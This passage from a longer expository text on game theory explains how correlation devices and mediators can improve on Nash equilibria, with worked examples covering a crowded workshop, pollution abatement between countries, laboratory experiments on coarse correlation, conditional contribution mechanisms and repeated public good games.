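The same counting limits how complicated the best device needs to be. With n players and two actions each, a corner uses at most 2n + 1 combinations of actions. A mediator for 20 players therefore needs at most 41 cards, although the game has more than a million combinations.

### Regular equilibria and generic games

A Nash equilibrium is regular if every unused action is strictly worse for the player than the ones they use, and if a small change in payoffs shifts the equilibrium probabilities smoothly. In the threshold game, the mixed equilibrium fails the second condition when contributing costs 0.5. At any lower cost there are two symmetric mixed equilibria. At 0.5 they merge into one, in which each player contributes half the time, and at any higher cost there are none. The theorem's conclusion still holds at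 0.5, because Rudov and colleagues prove that regularity is unnecessary if at least three players all have the same number of actions and use every one of them.

A result holds for generic games if payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never produce an exception. John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that every Nash equilibrium of a generic game is regular. Textbook games are more often exceptions than random games are, because they use round numbers and repeat the same payoff in many cells. The linear public good game with a multiplier of exactly 3 is an extreme case, because no player's own choice affects their profit.

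The theorem also does not rule out that the improvement is another Nash equilibrium, such as one in which a fixed pair contributes in the threshold game.

One consequence is that if a game has a single correlated equilibrium, so that signals change nothing, either nobody randomises or exactly two players do. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg find that if a game has only one coarse correlated equilibrium and it is mixed, exactly two players randomise, each between two actions.

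### From probabilities to payoffs

Independent mixing is a corner of the road game's polytope of correlated equilibria, yet the three-card device pays both players more. This is possible because the polytope describes probabilities. Calculating payoffs projects it onto a plane, where a corner can land inside the resulting figure. For the road game, that figure has four sides, with corners at (4, 1), (1, 4), (2.67, 2.67) and (1.67, 1.67). Independent mixing, the polytope's fifth corner, lands inside it at (2, 2). Similarly, a cube lit along its long diagonal casts a hexagonal shadow, and two of its eight corners fall in the middle.

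Rudov and colleagues prove that when three or more players randomise in a Nash equilibrium of a generic game, some correlated equilibrium has a strictly higher total payoff, though some players may be worse off. When at most two players randomise, there is no general rule for where the Nash payoffs lie within the set of correlated equilibrium payoffs, so each game must be checked separately.

The volunteer's dilemma shows why this result needs a generic game. With three players and a cost of 0.6, always volunteering gives a payoff of 0.4 whatever the others do. Any change that keeps everyone indifferent must therefore leave each player's expected payoff at 0.4. Small steps away from the equilibrium gain nothing, even though it is not a corner of the polytope. Naming a volunteer raises payoffs to 0.8 because players then strictly prefer to obey.

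Raising every player's payoff at once requires more randomisation. In a generic game with n players, it is enough for at least 8 + log₂ n of them to randomise. That means 12 players in a group of 16, 18 in a group of 1,024 and 28 in a group of about a million. Players who do not randomise also gain.

Raising n payoffs together takes about n independent directions. When k players randomise, at least 2ᵏ⁻³ directions are available. This minimum doubles with each additional player who randomises, which is why the requirement is logarithmic. The 8 is a margin required for the proof. Rudov and colleagues show that the number of randomising players required must grow roughly with the logarithm of the group size, but fewer can be enough in a particular game. In the threshold game, three players randomise and all three gain.

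### A venture that too many people join

These results compare a device with one given Nash equilibrium. Rudov and colleagues also construct games in which a device pays every player more than any Nash equilibrium does. Each player either stays out, which pays 0, or takes part, which pays f(θ), where θ is the share of the group that takes part. The function f is continuous, positive for some shares, and negative when everyone takes part. Rudov and colleagues suggest that these games can describe protests, crowded roads and some public goods whose value to each contributor depends on how many others contribute.

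Their numerical example uses f(θ) = 8θ(1 − θ) − 1. To illustrate, suppose that 1,000 residents can each pay to join a shared workshop, which has hardly any tools when few join and is too crowded when many do. Joining is worthwhile when between about 15 and 85 percent of residents are members, and a member's gain peaks at 1 when half are.

Residents get little of this gain in any Nash equilibrium. A resident who stays out gets 0. One who randomises must be indifferent between joining and staying out, so also expects 0. Residents who always join cannot make up the whole group, because f(1) is negative, so at least one other resident is willing to stay out and cannot expect to gain by joining. If that resident did join, the number of members would differ by at most one person in 1,000 from the number a resident who always joins would face. The slope of f is never steeper than 8, so a difference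 of 1/1,000 in θ changes a member's gain by at most 0.008. A resident who always joins can therefore expect to gain at most 0.008.

In the stable equilibrium, residents keep joining until about 85 percent are members and crowding has eliminated the benefit. As the group grows, the payoffs in every Nash equilibrium tend to zero, whether or not players randomise and whether or not they all use the same strategy.

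### Constructing a better equilibrium

A mediator can draw the share θ at random, then randomly pick that share of the residents and privately tell them to join. Because the game is symmetric, treating all residents alike does not reduce the highest total payoff the mediator can achieve. In any symmetric game with two actions, each corner of the set of symmetric correlated equilibria has at most three possible values of θ, however many players there are.

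A share θ of residents joins and each member gets f(θ), so the average payoff per resident is the expected value of θf(θ). Obedience adds two conditions.

- A resident told to join must expect a gain. Large shares count for more here, because a resident is more likely to hear "join" when θ is high. The condition is that the expected value of θf(θ) is at least zero. This is the average payoff itself, so the best device always meets the condition.
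- A resident told to stay out must not expect to gain by joining. The chance of hearing "stay out" is 1 − θ, so the expected value of (1 − θ)f(θ) must be at most zero.

Each share therefore matters only through two numbers, its value θf(θ) and its temptation (1 − θ)f(θ).

| Share told to join | A member's gain | Value | Temptation | Average payoff when mixed with "nobody joins" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
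| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.552 | 0.368 | 0.404 |
| 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.533 | 0.287 | 0.414 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.395 |
| 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 0.017 |

Each share θ corresponds to a point, with value on the horizontal axis and temptation on the vertical axis. As θ goes from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve. A device that draws between two shares lies on the line between their points, so all possible devices fill the curve's convex hull, the area inside a string pulled tight around it. Residents obey only if the device lies on or below the horizontal axis, so the best device is the point furthest to the right in that part of the hull.

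The point for any single share between 15 and 85 percent lies above the axis, because outsiders would want to join. The point for "nobody joins" lies below it, at (0, −1). A line from there to a point on the curve crosses the axis at the value divided by 1 plus the temptation, which gives the last column of the table. The crossing is furthest right at a share of about 0.646. With probability 0.773, the best device tells that share of players to join, and otherwise it tells nobody to join. The average payoff is √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

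A slightly more cautious version works for the 1,000 residents. The mediator tells 650 of them to join with probability 0.77 and tells nobody to join with probability 0.23. Those who hear "join" know that the workshop will have 650 members and gain 0.82 each. Those who hear "stay out" face a 54 percent chance that 650 others are joining and a 46 percent chance that nobody is. They would gain about 0.82 by joining in the first case and lose about 0.99 in the second, an average loss of 0.016, so they stay out. Before the draw, every resident expects 0.41, more than 50 times what anyone can expect in any Nash equilibrium.

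The mediator must keep the draw private. If the residents could see that 650 people were joining, others would join too, until the gain had almost disappeared. Because the workshop is occasionally empty, outsiders stay away the rest of the time, much as the risk of a clash kept a player told to yield from pressing.

A mediator who could give orders would have 60 percent of residents join every time, for an average of 0.552. The device calls on more than 60 percent because a higher share leaves fewer residents to hold back and gives each of them less to gain by joining, so the mediator can leave the workshop empty less often. Rudov and colleagues prove that the best device has the same two-outcome form, with a share above the ideal, whenever f is smooth, negative at both ends and zero at exactly two points. If f changes sign more often, the best device may randomise between two positive shares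 instead.

Mitsche, Saad and Saia (2013), in *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game*, study a large population deciding whether to visit a bar that is unpleasant when empty or overcrowded. Staying at home has a cost of 1 for each person. In one case from their family of examples, the cost of visiting the bar is 2.1 when it is empty, falls to 0 when 90 percent of people go, and rises to 1 when everyone goes. Every Nash equilibrium has a cost of 1 per person. A device that leaves the bar empty one time in twelve, and otherwise sends 90 percent of people there, reduces the average cost to 0.175. But they find that if an empty bar is no worse than staying at home, the best correlated equilibrium is the best Nash equilibrium. The device then has no bad outcome with which to deter people told to stay at home from going.

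### When those who stay out also benefit

Residents who stay out of the workshop gain nothing from it, whereas a public good in the strict sense would benefit them too. Rudov and colleagues point out that any symmetric two-action game has the same incentives as one in which staying out gives a payoff of 0, but that setting this payoff to 0 can change comparisons of total welfare. For some public goods, it reverses the result.

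Suppose that each resident, member or not, also gains 4θ from the workshop, perhaps because members repair things for the neighbourhood. In a large group, one person's effect on θ is negligible, so residents make the same choices as before. In the Nash equilibrium with 85 percent membership, everyone now gets about 3.41. The best device for the original game gives them about 2.41, because membership then averages only 50 percent.

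No other device raises the average payoff above 3.41 either. The average payoff is the expected value of θf(θ) + 4θ. Players obey only if the expected value of (1 − θ)f(θ) is zero or negative, so subtracting it cannot lower the average. The resulting expression, θf(θ) + 4θ − (1 − θ)f(θ), is at most 3.41 for every share θ, so the average payoff is also at most 3.41.

The device helped in the original game by preventing overcrowding. But when each additional member benefits the rest of the group enough, Nash play has the advantage of drawing in more people, even though they join only for their own benefit.

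### The mediation value

Ashlagi and colleagues define the mediation value as the ratio of the highest total payoff in a correlated equilibrium to the highest in a Nash equilibrium. A value above 1 means that a signal can give the players a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium. The mediation value is at most 4/3 when two players have two actions each and no payoff is negative, but in the workshop game it grows without limit as residents are added.

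The ratio can be infinite with only three players. In the following game from Ashlagi and colleagues, player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses left or right, and player 3 chooses west or east. Each cell lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| | Left, west | Right, west | Left, east | Right, east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |

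In every Nash equilibrium, player 2 chooses left, player 3 chooses west, and all three players get nothing. A device can instead toss a coin that only players 2 and 3 see. On heads, player 2 plays right and player 3 plays west. On tails, player 2 plays left and player 3 plays east. Player 1 picks a row at random. Players 1, 2 and 3 then get 3, 1 and 0.25 on average, so each does better than in any Nash equilibrium.

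This arrangement works only if player 1 cannot see the coin. The top row pays 1 more than the bottom row on heads and 1 less on tails, so without seeing the coin, player 1 is willing to pick either. If player 1 could see it, they would pick the top row on heads and the bottom row on tails, and players 2 and 3 would no longer both want to follow their recommendations.

Ashlagi and colleagues prove that a two-player game with no negative payoffs cannot have an infinite ratio, because some Nash equilibrium has a positive total unless every payoff in the game is zero. They also show that the ratio can be arbitrarily large once one of the two players has a third action, using a game in which one cell contains a very large prize for player 1. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, player 2 has to keep player 1 indifferent, so the larger the prize, the less often player 2 makes it available, and its expected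 value stays small. A device does not have to keep player 1 indifferent, so it can award the prize often enough to raise the total by any amount. A large ratio may therefore reflect a very large gain for one player.

Gains in simpler investment games can be smaller. In an example from Ashlagi and colleagues, three players choose between two options, which could be a venture and a bank. The venture pays 24 to a lone investor and 12 each to two, but nothing if all three invest. The bank pays 8 to each customer. The highest total in a Nash equilibrium is 32, for instance when two players choose the venture and the third chooses the bank. If only one player chose the venture, the total would be 40, but either of the others could then earn 12 instead of 8 by switching.

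A device can rule out the two cases in which all three players make the same choice and draw each of the other six combinations with equal probability. A player told to invest expects 16, compared with 8 at the bank. A player told to use the bank expects 8 whether they do so or invest instead. On average, each player earns 12, for a total of 36. This is a Pareto improvement on the pure equilibrium, because the bank's customer gains 4 and the two investors lose nothing. However, one player does better in another Nash equilibrium, where that player always invests and earns 16, while the other two each invest with probability one third and earn 8.

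This example has a mediation value of 9/8. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the value cannot exceed about 1.62 in any game of this kind with two options whose payoffs stay constant or fall linearly as more players choose them. If the payoffs can fall nonlinearly, the value has no upper limit, even with three players. Signals cannot raise the total payoff above the best Nash total when there are only two players and payoffs never rise with the number of users. The same is true when the options are identical and each additional user adds no more to an option's total payoff than the previous one did.

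The ratio also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Giving every workshop resident an extra 10 changes nobody's incentives and leaves the gain from the device at about 0.4 each. But with 1,000 residents, the ratio falls from above 50 to about 1.04.

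## Emission cuts agreed before the signal is drawn

In the workshop game, residents hear a recommendation and then decide whether to follow it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players accept or refuse the device before the draw, and those who accept must carry out whatever it selects. This commitment can make every player better off in games where recommendations that players are free to ignore change nothing, including a standard model of countries cutting pollution.

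### Accepting before or after the recommendation

Moulin and Vial introduced the concept in *Strategically Zero-Sum Games* (1978). A device is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player and every fixed action b,

Σ p(a, s) · u(a, s) ≥ Σ p(a, s) · u(b, s)

This condition looks like the obedience constraint, but it sums over every recommendation a as well as every combination s of the other players' actions. The left side is the player's expected payoff from accepting the device. The right side is the player's expected payoff from refusing it and playing b, without learning anything about the draw, while the others still follow the device.

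Adding up a player's obedience constraints for the same alternative b gives this inequality, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one. The reverse is not true, because a loss from obeying one recommendation can be offset by a gain from obeying another. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a device gives both players the same move, choosing rock, paper or scissors with probability one third each. A player who hears "rock" knows the other has also heard "rock", and would switch to paper. But before the draw, a player gains nothing by refusing to follow the device, since any fixed move wins, loses and ties equally often.

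The timing makes no difference if each player has only two actions. Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta note this for two-player games in *Coarse Correlation and Coordination in a Game* (2017). In the road game, a player who refuses and always presses departs from the device's recommendation only when it recommends yielding, which leaves the ordinary obedience constraint. The same argument covers the volunteer's dilemma and the workshop, whatever the number of players.

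Coarse correlation also fails to improve on the Nash equilibrium in the linear public good game with f = 2. A player who refuses the device and gives nothing does better on every draw that would have required them to contribute, so no player accepts a device that ever requires them to contribute.

### The abatement game

Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Coarse Correlated Equilibria in an Abatement Game*, study two countries that each choose how much pollution to cut, or abate. The model comes from Scott Barrett's 1994 work on environmental agreements. If a country abates q and the two countries together abate Q, its payoff is

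aQ − bQ² − cq²

The first two terms are the benefit of cleaner air, which both countries share. The number a sets the value of the first unit of abatement, and b sets how quickly the value of further units falls. The last term is the country's own cost, which rises faster when c is larger.

Their numerical example uses a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1. Setting a to 100 avoids small decimals and changes only the units, so the payoff below is 100Q − 2Q² − q².

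If the other country abates y, a country's best reply is to abate (100 − 4y)/6, so each abates less when it expects the other to abate more. In the only Nash equilibrium, both abate 10 and each gets 1,100. In general, each country's Nash abatement is a/(2(2b + c)). If both abated 11.11, each would get 1,111.1, the highest equal payoff, but either could then gain by abating only 9.26.

This game has a smooth, strictly concave potential, so its only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium can do better, and the best one uses a fair coin to decide which country abates more.

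| | Country 1 abates | Country 2 abates | Payoff of country 1 | Payoff of country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 10 | 10 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Coin lands on heads | 12.24 | 8.91 | 1,070.5 | 1,141.0 |
| Coin lands on tails | 8.91 | 12.24 | 1,141.0 | 1,070.5 |
| Average over the toss | 10.58 | 10.58 | 1,105.8 | 1,105.8 |
| Highest joint payoff | 11.11 | 11.11 | 1,111.1 | 1,111.1 |

Before the toss, each country expects a payoff 5.8 higher than in the Nash equilibrium. Since there is only one Nash equilibrium, no equilibrium with independent choices gives either country as much as the lottery does. After the toss, however, the country with the larger share of the cuts gets less than its Nash payoff.

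### Why both countries accept

The two amounts always add up to 21.15, so a country that accepts knows what total abatement will be. A country that refuses must choose a fixed amount while the other's abatement still depends on the coin, so the total is uncertain. This uncertainty lowers the expected benefit because each extra unit of abatement is worth less than the one before.

Suppose that a country refuses and always abates the average, 10.58. The other country's abatement varies by 1.67 in either direction, with a variance of 2.77. This variation lowers the refusing country's payoff by b times the variance, or 5.5. Keeping its own abatement constant raises its payoff by c times the variance, or 2.8, which leaves a net loss of about 2.8. If the country instead cuts its abatement to 9.62, the best reply to an average of 10.58, it gains back the same 2.8. Refusing and accepting therefore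 give equal payoffs, so neither country has a reason to refuse.

The same calculation shows how to choose the amounts. Let the average abatement be 10 + d. A country that refuses would then want to abate 5d/3 less than the average, which would gain it 25d²/3. The lottery needs a variance of at least 25d²/3 to cancel this gain. With that variance, each country's expected payoff is

1,100 + 20d − 52d²/3

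This is highest when d is about 0.58, which gives the amounts in the table. More abatement would bring the countries closer to the joint optimum, but the loss from the larger variance needed to keep both in the scheme would exceed the gain. Moulin and colleagues prove that no other coarse correlated equilibrium, however complicated, has a higher total payoff.

### How much the lottery can gain

The gain in this example is about 0.5 percent of the Nash payoff. Nash play already achieves 99 percent of the highest joint payoff, and the lottery closes about half of the remaining gap. Moulin and colleagues called the gain small in the abstract of an earlier version, but argued in the 2014 version that half a percent can be a large amount when countries have so much at stake.

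Across all values of b and c, the gain peaks at just under 0.6 percent, when c is roughly 0.6 times b, according to the formula that Moulin and colleagues derive. The lottery improves on the Nash equilibrium only when c is less than b, and there the Nash payoff is already within 3 percent of the highest joint payoff. If c is at least as large as b, as in the shared garden, where b = 1 and c = 4, the Nash equilibrium is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. This is because randomising reduces the payoff of a country that accepts by at least as much as it reduces the payoff of one that refuses. Better coordination would be most valuable in these cases, since the Nash payoff falls towards three quarters of the highest joint payoff as c grows relative to b.

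Gains can be much larger when each unit contributed costs the same. Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Improving Nash by coarse correlation*, find a substantial improvement in a public good game of this type. Suppose two neighbours contribute to a shared good and each gets 12Q − Q² − 8q, where Q is the total contribution and q is their own. Any contributions that total 2 are a Nash equilibrium. If both give 1, each gets 12.

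A coin toss could instead decide which neighbour gives 4 and which gives nothing. The one who gives gets 0 and the other gets 32, so each averages 16. A neighbour who refused would do best to give nothing and would also average 16, so both are willing to accept. The toss raises each neighbour's expected payoff by a third and reaches the highest joint payoff in the game. But in a Nash equilibrium where one neighbour gives both units, the other gets 20 and would be worse off with the toss.

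### More countries and a different objective

Dokka, Moulin and colleagues (2022), in *Equilibrium design in an n-player quadratic game*, extend the abatement game to n countries with the same payoff formula. Each country's Nash abatement is then a/(2(nb + c)), and coarse correlation can still help only if c is smaller than b. They also consider a mediator, such as an environmental agency, that wants to maximise abatement rather than the countries' payoffs.

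Maximizing payoffs conflicts with maximizing abatement. In the two-country example, the lottery with the highest payoffs raises abatement by just under 6 percent. The lottery with the highest abatement raises it by 53 percent but lowers payoffs by 35 percent. In that lottery, a coin toss decides which country abates 30.6 while the other abates nothing, and each country's expected payoff is only 719.

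Both countries would still accept this lottery, because a country that refused alone would also expect 719. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no country gain by refusing while the other stays in the scheme. The scheme doesn't have to be better than no scheme, so it can leave all countries worse off than Nash play. The 53 percent figure also depends on an unrealistic feature of the formula. The shared benefit peaks at total abatement of 25, so the last few units harm both countries.

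In this example, a mediator can raise abatement by at most 11.5 percent while keeping payoffs at or above the Nash level. Dokka and colleagues find that the improvement shrinks as more countries take part. In their simulations with a = b = 1 and c = 0.78, it falls from about 8 percent with three countries to about 2 percent with ten and less than 0.1 percent with a hundred.

### After the coin lands

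Each country learns from its own instruction what the other country will do. If it can still change its decision, it will abate less whichever way the coin landed.

| Instruction | The other country abates | Best reply | Gain from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abate 12.24 | 8.91 | 10.73 | 6.9 |
| Abate 8.91 | 12.24 | 8.51 | 0.5 |

A country that accepted the lottery and then disobeyed would gain 3.7 on average. For the scheme to work, countries must therefore bind themselves before the toss, for instance by letting an agency control their abatement. A country that refuses must also not learn the result. If it could see the other's abatement before choosing its own, it would gain the same 3.7, and neither country would then want to accept.

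One objection is that the concept assumes away part of the free-rider problem. Climate agreements are difficult mainly because each country would prefer to do less than it promised, and here the countries cannot break their promises. If they can bind themselves, they could also sign a treaty that takes effect only if both join and requires each to abate 11.11. Each country's payoff would then be 1,111.1, which is higher than under the lottery.

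Dokka and colleagues reply that each country in their model decides independently whether to accept the mediator's lottery, rather than signing a contract with fixed targets. Accepting is in a country's own interest as long as the others accept. They compare this with the commitment that countries made in the 1992 United Nations climate convention, and suggest that the European Commission could act as the mediator for the European Union's emissions trading scheme. Moulin and colleagues also make the comparison with the convention, but acknowledge that they have no precise real-life example. Dokka and colleagues explain why countries would join voluntarily, but not what would make a country that lost the toss carry out the larger cut.

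Another defence of coarse correlated equilibrium does not need a mediator. If players repeat a game many times and adjust their choices until none of them would have done noticeably better by always playing one fixed action, the overall pattern of their play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. That equilibrium can be good or bad for the players, and Dokka and colleagues leave open whether any such process leads to a particular equilibrium that a mediator might want.

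### An experiment in which few pairs accepted

Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation*, tested in the laboratory whether people would accept such a lottery. Participants at Lancaster University played the following game, with payoffs in pounds.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| B | 1, 4 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| C | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 5 |

Action A strictly dominates C, and X strictly dominates Y. Once players rule out C and Y, A also dominates B, and X dominates Z. A and X is therefore the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium, and it pays each player £3.

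The lottery selected AX, BY or CZ with equal probability, giving each player £3.33 on average. If one player accepted the lottery, the other could expect at most £2.67 from refusing, by playing A or X, so accepting was better. But a player who could choose after seeing the draw would sometimes disobey it. At BY, for example, the column player gets £2 and could get £4 by switching to X.

In the main version, 48 people played 20 rounds with changing partners. Both players accepted the lottery in only 31 of 480 pairs, or 6.5 percent. Both refused in 63.5 percent of pairs, and 78 percent of those went on to play the Nash equilibrium. Individual players accepted 22 percent of the time, and less often as the rounds went on. Both players accepted in only 9.2 percent of pairs when partners stayed the same, and in 4.6 percent in a version with several payoff tables.

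Risk aversion or a dislike of unequal payoffs is unlikely to explain the low acceptance rate in the game. When other people chose individually between a certain £3 and an equal chance of £2, £3 or £5, they took the lottery 71 percent of the time. In a further version, one person's choice determined the payoffs of two people, who could end up with unequal amounts. Participants still chose the lottery 66 percent of the time.

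Georgalos and colleagues attribute the refusals mainly to the risk that the other player would refuse. A player who accepts alone expects only £1.67 if the other plays the Nash action, while a pair who both refuse can get £3 each. Accepting is worthwhile only if the other player is at least two-thirds likely to accept. The actual acceptance rate was 22 percent, so refusing was usually the better choice. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, and the participants settled on this safer equilibrium even though the other paid more.

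The abatement lottery is even more fragile. If the other country accepts, a country can do equally well by refusing and abating 9.62. If the other country refuses and abates 10, accepting leaves a country about 9 worse off than playing the Nash equilibrium. Any doubt that the other country will accept therefore makes refusing better. A lottery with a slightly larger variance would give the countries a positive reason to accept but reduce the already small gain.

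Georgalos and colleagues tested only one type of lottery, in games with an obvious Nash equilibrium that pays both players equally. They suggest that people might accept the lottery more often in a game whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed, where refusing it would not lead to such a clear alternative.

### Contributions that depend on other contributions

Players no longer risk being the only one to accept if they can make their commitments conditional. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, propose a simple method in which each person states the smallest number of contributors that would make them willing to contribute too. A computer then finds the largest group whose members' conditions can all be met together and collects contributions only from its members.

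*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) describes an early test with groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, every member had 10 points to keep or contribute, and each contribution gave each of the five members 6 points. This is a linear public good game with a multiplier of 3, so keeping the points is a dominant action and neither ordinary nor coarse correlation can raise payoffs above the Nash level.

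The mechanism changes those incentives. If everyone agrees to contribute only if the other four do, all five contribute and get 30 points each. If one member switches to "never", the others' condition fails, so nobody contributes and all five get 10. The member who switched loses 20 points, instead of gaining the 4 that free riding would bring if the others still contributed.

Many other equilibria exist, including one in which nobody ever contributes. Reischmann and Oechssler's argument for the better ones relies on messages that players can send without risk. Suppose three members contribute on condition that at least two others do, and the remaining two never contribute. Either of those two can safely switch to "only if all four others contribute". Nothing changes if only one switches, but if both do, all five contribute and everyone is better off. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if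 players adjust their messages in this cautious way, the only stable outcomes are Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the five-person game, this means at least four members contribute.

In Reischmann's experiment, 195 people used either this mechanism or ordinary voluntary contributions. Over the last ten rounds, groups whose members all knew one another's benefits contributed 93 percent of the time with the mechanism and 60 percent without it. In other groups, each member had a 20 percent chance of getting no benefit from the public good, and members knew only their own situation. Those who benefited contributed 81 percent of the time with the mechanism and 53 percent without it, although cooperation in the mechanism groups fell sharply at the end. Only about half of the messages followed the cautious rule, so the theory predicted where groups settled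 better than individual choices.

This mechanism also requires some enforcement, because someone has to collect the contributions once the conditions hold. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends it to contributions of any size, with each player offering to give a certain amount if the total reaches a certain level. In the abatement example, each country could offer to abate 11.11 if the total reached 22.22. If one country withdrew and both went back to abating 10, it would get 1,100 instead of 1,111.1, so both would prefer to keep their offers, and no lottery would be needed.

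## Contribution games with no fixed end

The conditional offers described above need someone to collect the money. People who deal with each other repeatedly can enforce contributions themselves by refusing to give anything after someone cheats. This threat fails in a linear public good game of known length because nobody can be punished after the last round. It can work if nobody knows which round is the last. Patient players who see each other's contributions can then reach the best outcome without any signal. Signals can still help players who are impatient, who see contributions imperfectly, or who must agree on turns and punishments.

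### How patient players must be

Suppose the three players in the linear game with f = 2 each receive a new €10 every round. The discount factor, δ, measures their patience, so a euro in the next round is worth δ euros to them now. It can also represent the probability of another round.

The players give everything until someone gives less, and after that nobody ever gives again. Each player earns €10 a round under this plan. A player who keeps the money earns €13.33 once and nothing afterwards. The cheater gains €3.33 now but loses €10 in every later round, a loss worth 10δ/(1 − δ) today. The loss is at least as large as the gain if δ is 0.25 or more.

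With n players, each euro withheld gains the cheat 1 − f/n now and costs f − 1 in every later round, so full contribution requires

δ ≥ (n − f)/(f(n − 1))

The threat is credible because giving nothing is each player's best reply once the others have stopped. The four farmers who share irrigation, with f = 3.2, need a discount factor of only about 0.08. Larger groups need a higher discount factor if f stays the same. At f = 2, ten players need 0.44, and the required factor approaches 0.5 as the group grows.

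At a discount factor of 0.25 or above, a signal cannot improve on the best Nash equilibrium of the three-player game. Total profit equals total contributions at f = 2, so the players can earn at most €30 a round between them, and they already earn that in the best Nash equilibrium.

This is a case of the folk theorem. Under mild conditions, sufficiently patient players who see each other's actions can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) traces the idea back at least to James Friedman's work in 1971. Players who know which round is last need something more, such as the deposits proposed in *Refundable Deposits* (2026), which players choose to make from their earnings during the game.

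Players may fail to cooperate even when they are patient enough. Kawamura and Tse (2019), in *Experimental Evidence*, had 132 people play in groups of four with f = 2, for which the formula gives a threshold of one third. The probability of another round was 0.4, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the session. In the first round of each game, participants contributed 28, 37 and 39 percent of the time respectively, and only the difference between 28 and 39 percent was statistically significant.

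Kawamura and Tse also consider a player who thinks each partner is equally likely to follow the plan or never contribute. Contributing is worthwhile for this player only if the discount factor is at least 0.8. With three players, the threshold is about 0.57, more than twice the 0.25 that is enough when everyone trusts the plan.

### Agreeing on whom to punish

Ending all cooperation hurts the innocent players as much as the cheat. A milder plan also works and requires the same level of patience from the players. In the round after someone cheats, the cheat contributes €10 while the other two contribute nothing, and then everyone returns to full contribution.

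The cheat loses €3.33 in that round instead of earning €10. At δ = 0.25, this difference of €13.33 is worth €3.33 one round earlier, which equals the gain from cheating. The cheat is also willing to pay, because refusing only delays the payment and the return to full contribution by a round. The other two earn €6.67 each while the cheat makes amends, whereas under the harsher plan they would earn nothing from then on.

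The milder plan requires everyone to agree on who owes the payment. That is easy if everyone sees a single player cheat. If two players cheat in the same round, or nobody is sure who cheated, a public lottery can decide who pays.

Punishment can also lower the payoffs of those who carry it out. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) uses a common solution, in which the other players punish a cheat for a long but limited time and then receive a bonus for doing so. According to *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025), the standard folk theorem may require the punishers to randomise. It is then hard to check that they are using the right probabilities. A mediator could draw their actions at random, tell them privately, and publish the instructions after the round so that everyone could see whether they had obeyed.

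### One signal or a new one each round

A device can send signals once, before the game starts, or in every round. *Subgame Perfect Correlated Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Prokopovych and Smith, 2003) takes this distinction from work by Françoise Forges in 1985 and 1986. In some games without discounting, the two kinds of device allow the same payoffs, but in others, players who learn their instructions too early have a reason to disobey them.

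Prokopovych and Smith give an example with two rounds of chicken, in which second-round payoffs count half as much. If both players yield, each gets 8. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 10. If neither yields, both get nothing.

Under the plan, both players yield in the first round. If they do, a mediator draws one of three equally likely cards for the second round, as in the road game, giving each player an expected payoff of 20/3. If one player presses in the first round, that player must yield to the other in the second and gets 2.

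A player who presses in the first round gains 2 but lowers their expected second-round payoff from 20/3 to 2, a loss of about 2.33 after discounting. The loss is larger than the gain, so both players yield.

Now suppose the mediator hands out the second-round instructions at the start. A player told to yield in the second round expects only 5 from it. Pressing in the first round still gains 2 but now loses only 1.5, so this player cheats. The plan works only if players don't know their second-round instructions when they make their first-round choices.

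Without a correlation device, no equilibrium would have both players yielding in the first round. The threat works in a game of known length because chicken, unlike the linear public good game, has several equilibria that the players can use in the last round as rewards and punishments.

### When players are too impatient

In the linear game with three players and f = 2, no device helps if δ is below 0.25. In the round where expected total contributions are highest, at M, the players together give up M/3 by contributing, because each loses a third of whatever they give. In return, they can expect a joint profit of at most M in each later round, which is worth at most Mδ/(1 − δ) today. If δ is below 0.25, that is less than M/3 unless M is zero. At least one player would then do better to stop contributing for good, which guarantees a profit of at least zero. M must therefore be zero, regardless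 of what the players learn or when.

A device can help if the temptation to cheat depends on what the others do. In an example from Prokopovych and Smith, two players each get 1 if both contribute. If only one contributes, that player loses 0.4 and the other gets 2. The first contribution raises the total payoff by 1.6 and the second by only 0.4, so a player gains 1 by keeping the money if the other contributes and 0.4 if the other doesn't.

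If the discount factor δ is below 0.5, the players cannot both contribute in a round when each knows that the other will. Their future payoffs add up to at most 2 a round, so at least one player expects no more than 1 a round and would rather take the extra 1 now. They can still take turns, which at δ = 0.45 gives the following average payoffs per round.

| Arrangement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
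|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Players take turns, starting with player 1 | 0.34 | 1.26 | 1.60 |
| A public coin decides who starts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Private recommendations each round | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| Both always contribute (not an equilibrium) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

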